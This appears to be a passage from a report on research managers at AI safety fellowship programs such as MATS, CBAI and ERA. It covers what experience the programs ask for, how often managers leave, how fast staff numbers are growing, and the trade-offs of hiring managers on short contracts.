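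GovAI prefers research experience but doesn't require it. CBAI wants people who understand research "from the inside", and counts consulting and policy analysis as well as academic work. It also gives strong candidates a paid task, such as commenting on a research proposal, which tests the relevant ability more directly than a degree does. A physicist with a PhD may give poor comments on a policy paper, while a former product manager may see at once that no result would count as failure under a research plan.

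Programs that require more experience also face the shortage of senior supervisors that MATS found in its 2025 interviews. A team can partly make up for this shortage by having one or two experienced researchers whom the other managers consult. The other managers still need to have done enough research to notice when something looks wrong and ask about it. Scholars whose mentors are often away need a more experienced manager than those who see a mentor or a postdoc every week.

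### Where managers come from and go

Holmes joined MATS at the start of 2025 and wrote his account as he was leaving to continue research management at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Avery Griffin, another contributor to the recruiting post, had been a MATS scholar before he became a manager, and has also left the job. Other managers moved up within MATS and now serve as chief of staff, interim scientific director, and head of the residency program. Others came to MATS from elsewhere. One of the managers running the MATS extension came from the AI Security Institute, and a research manager had done similar work at AI Safety Camp.

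MATS does not appear to publish how long its managers stay, but its growth alone would mean that many are new. According to *Recruiting Lead* (2026), it planned to fill more than 40 posts and double its staff within a year, so by the end about half the staff would have worked there for less than a year. A manager's normal probation in 2025 was 16 weeks, longer than the main phase of the autumn 2026 cohort.

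Scholars in a ten-week program may never notice this turnover, but those in an extension of 6 to 12 months are more likely to lose the manager who knows the project's history and what the mentor meant by earlier brief comments. Meeting notes can preserve some of this knowledge, but the scholar still has to decide how much to confide in the new manager.

Seasonal programs find it harder to keep a manager busy all year. CBAI warns applicants that its fellowship periods are intense and the months between them much slower, and it wants people who will stay for at least a year. ERA has been willing to hire part-time managers on contract. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a former MARS manager recommends contracts of about three months to researchers who have not yet found a permanent job. In that time, a manager can observe five research groups, with 15 to 20 scholars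 in total, and get to know five mentors who may later recommend or hire the manager.

The same person acknowledges that contract managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum, and can find the work emotionally draining, and advises anyone without a first-author paper to write one before taking a contract. This person also assumes that most contract managers will go back to research, so a program that relies on contracts will have to train new managers for the next cohort.
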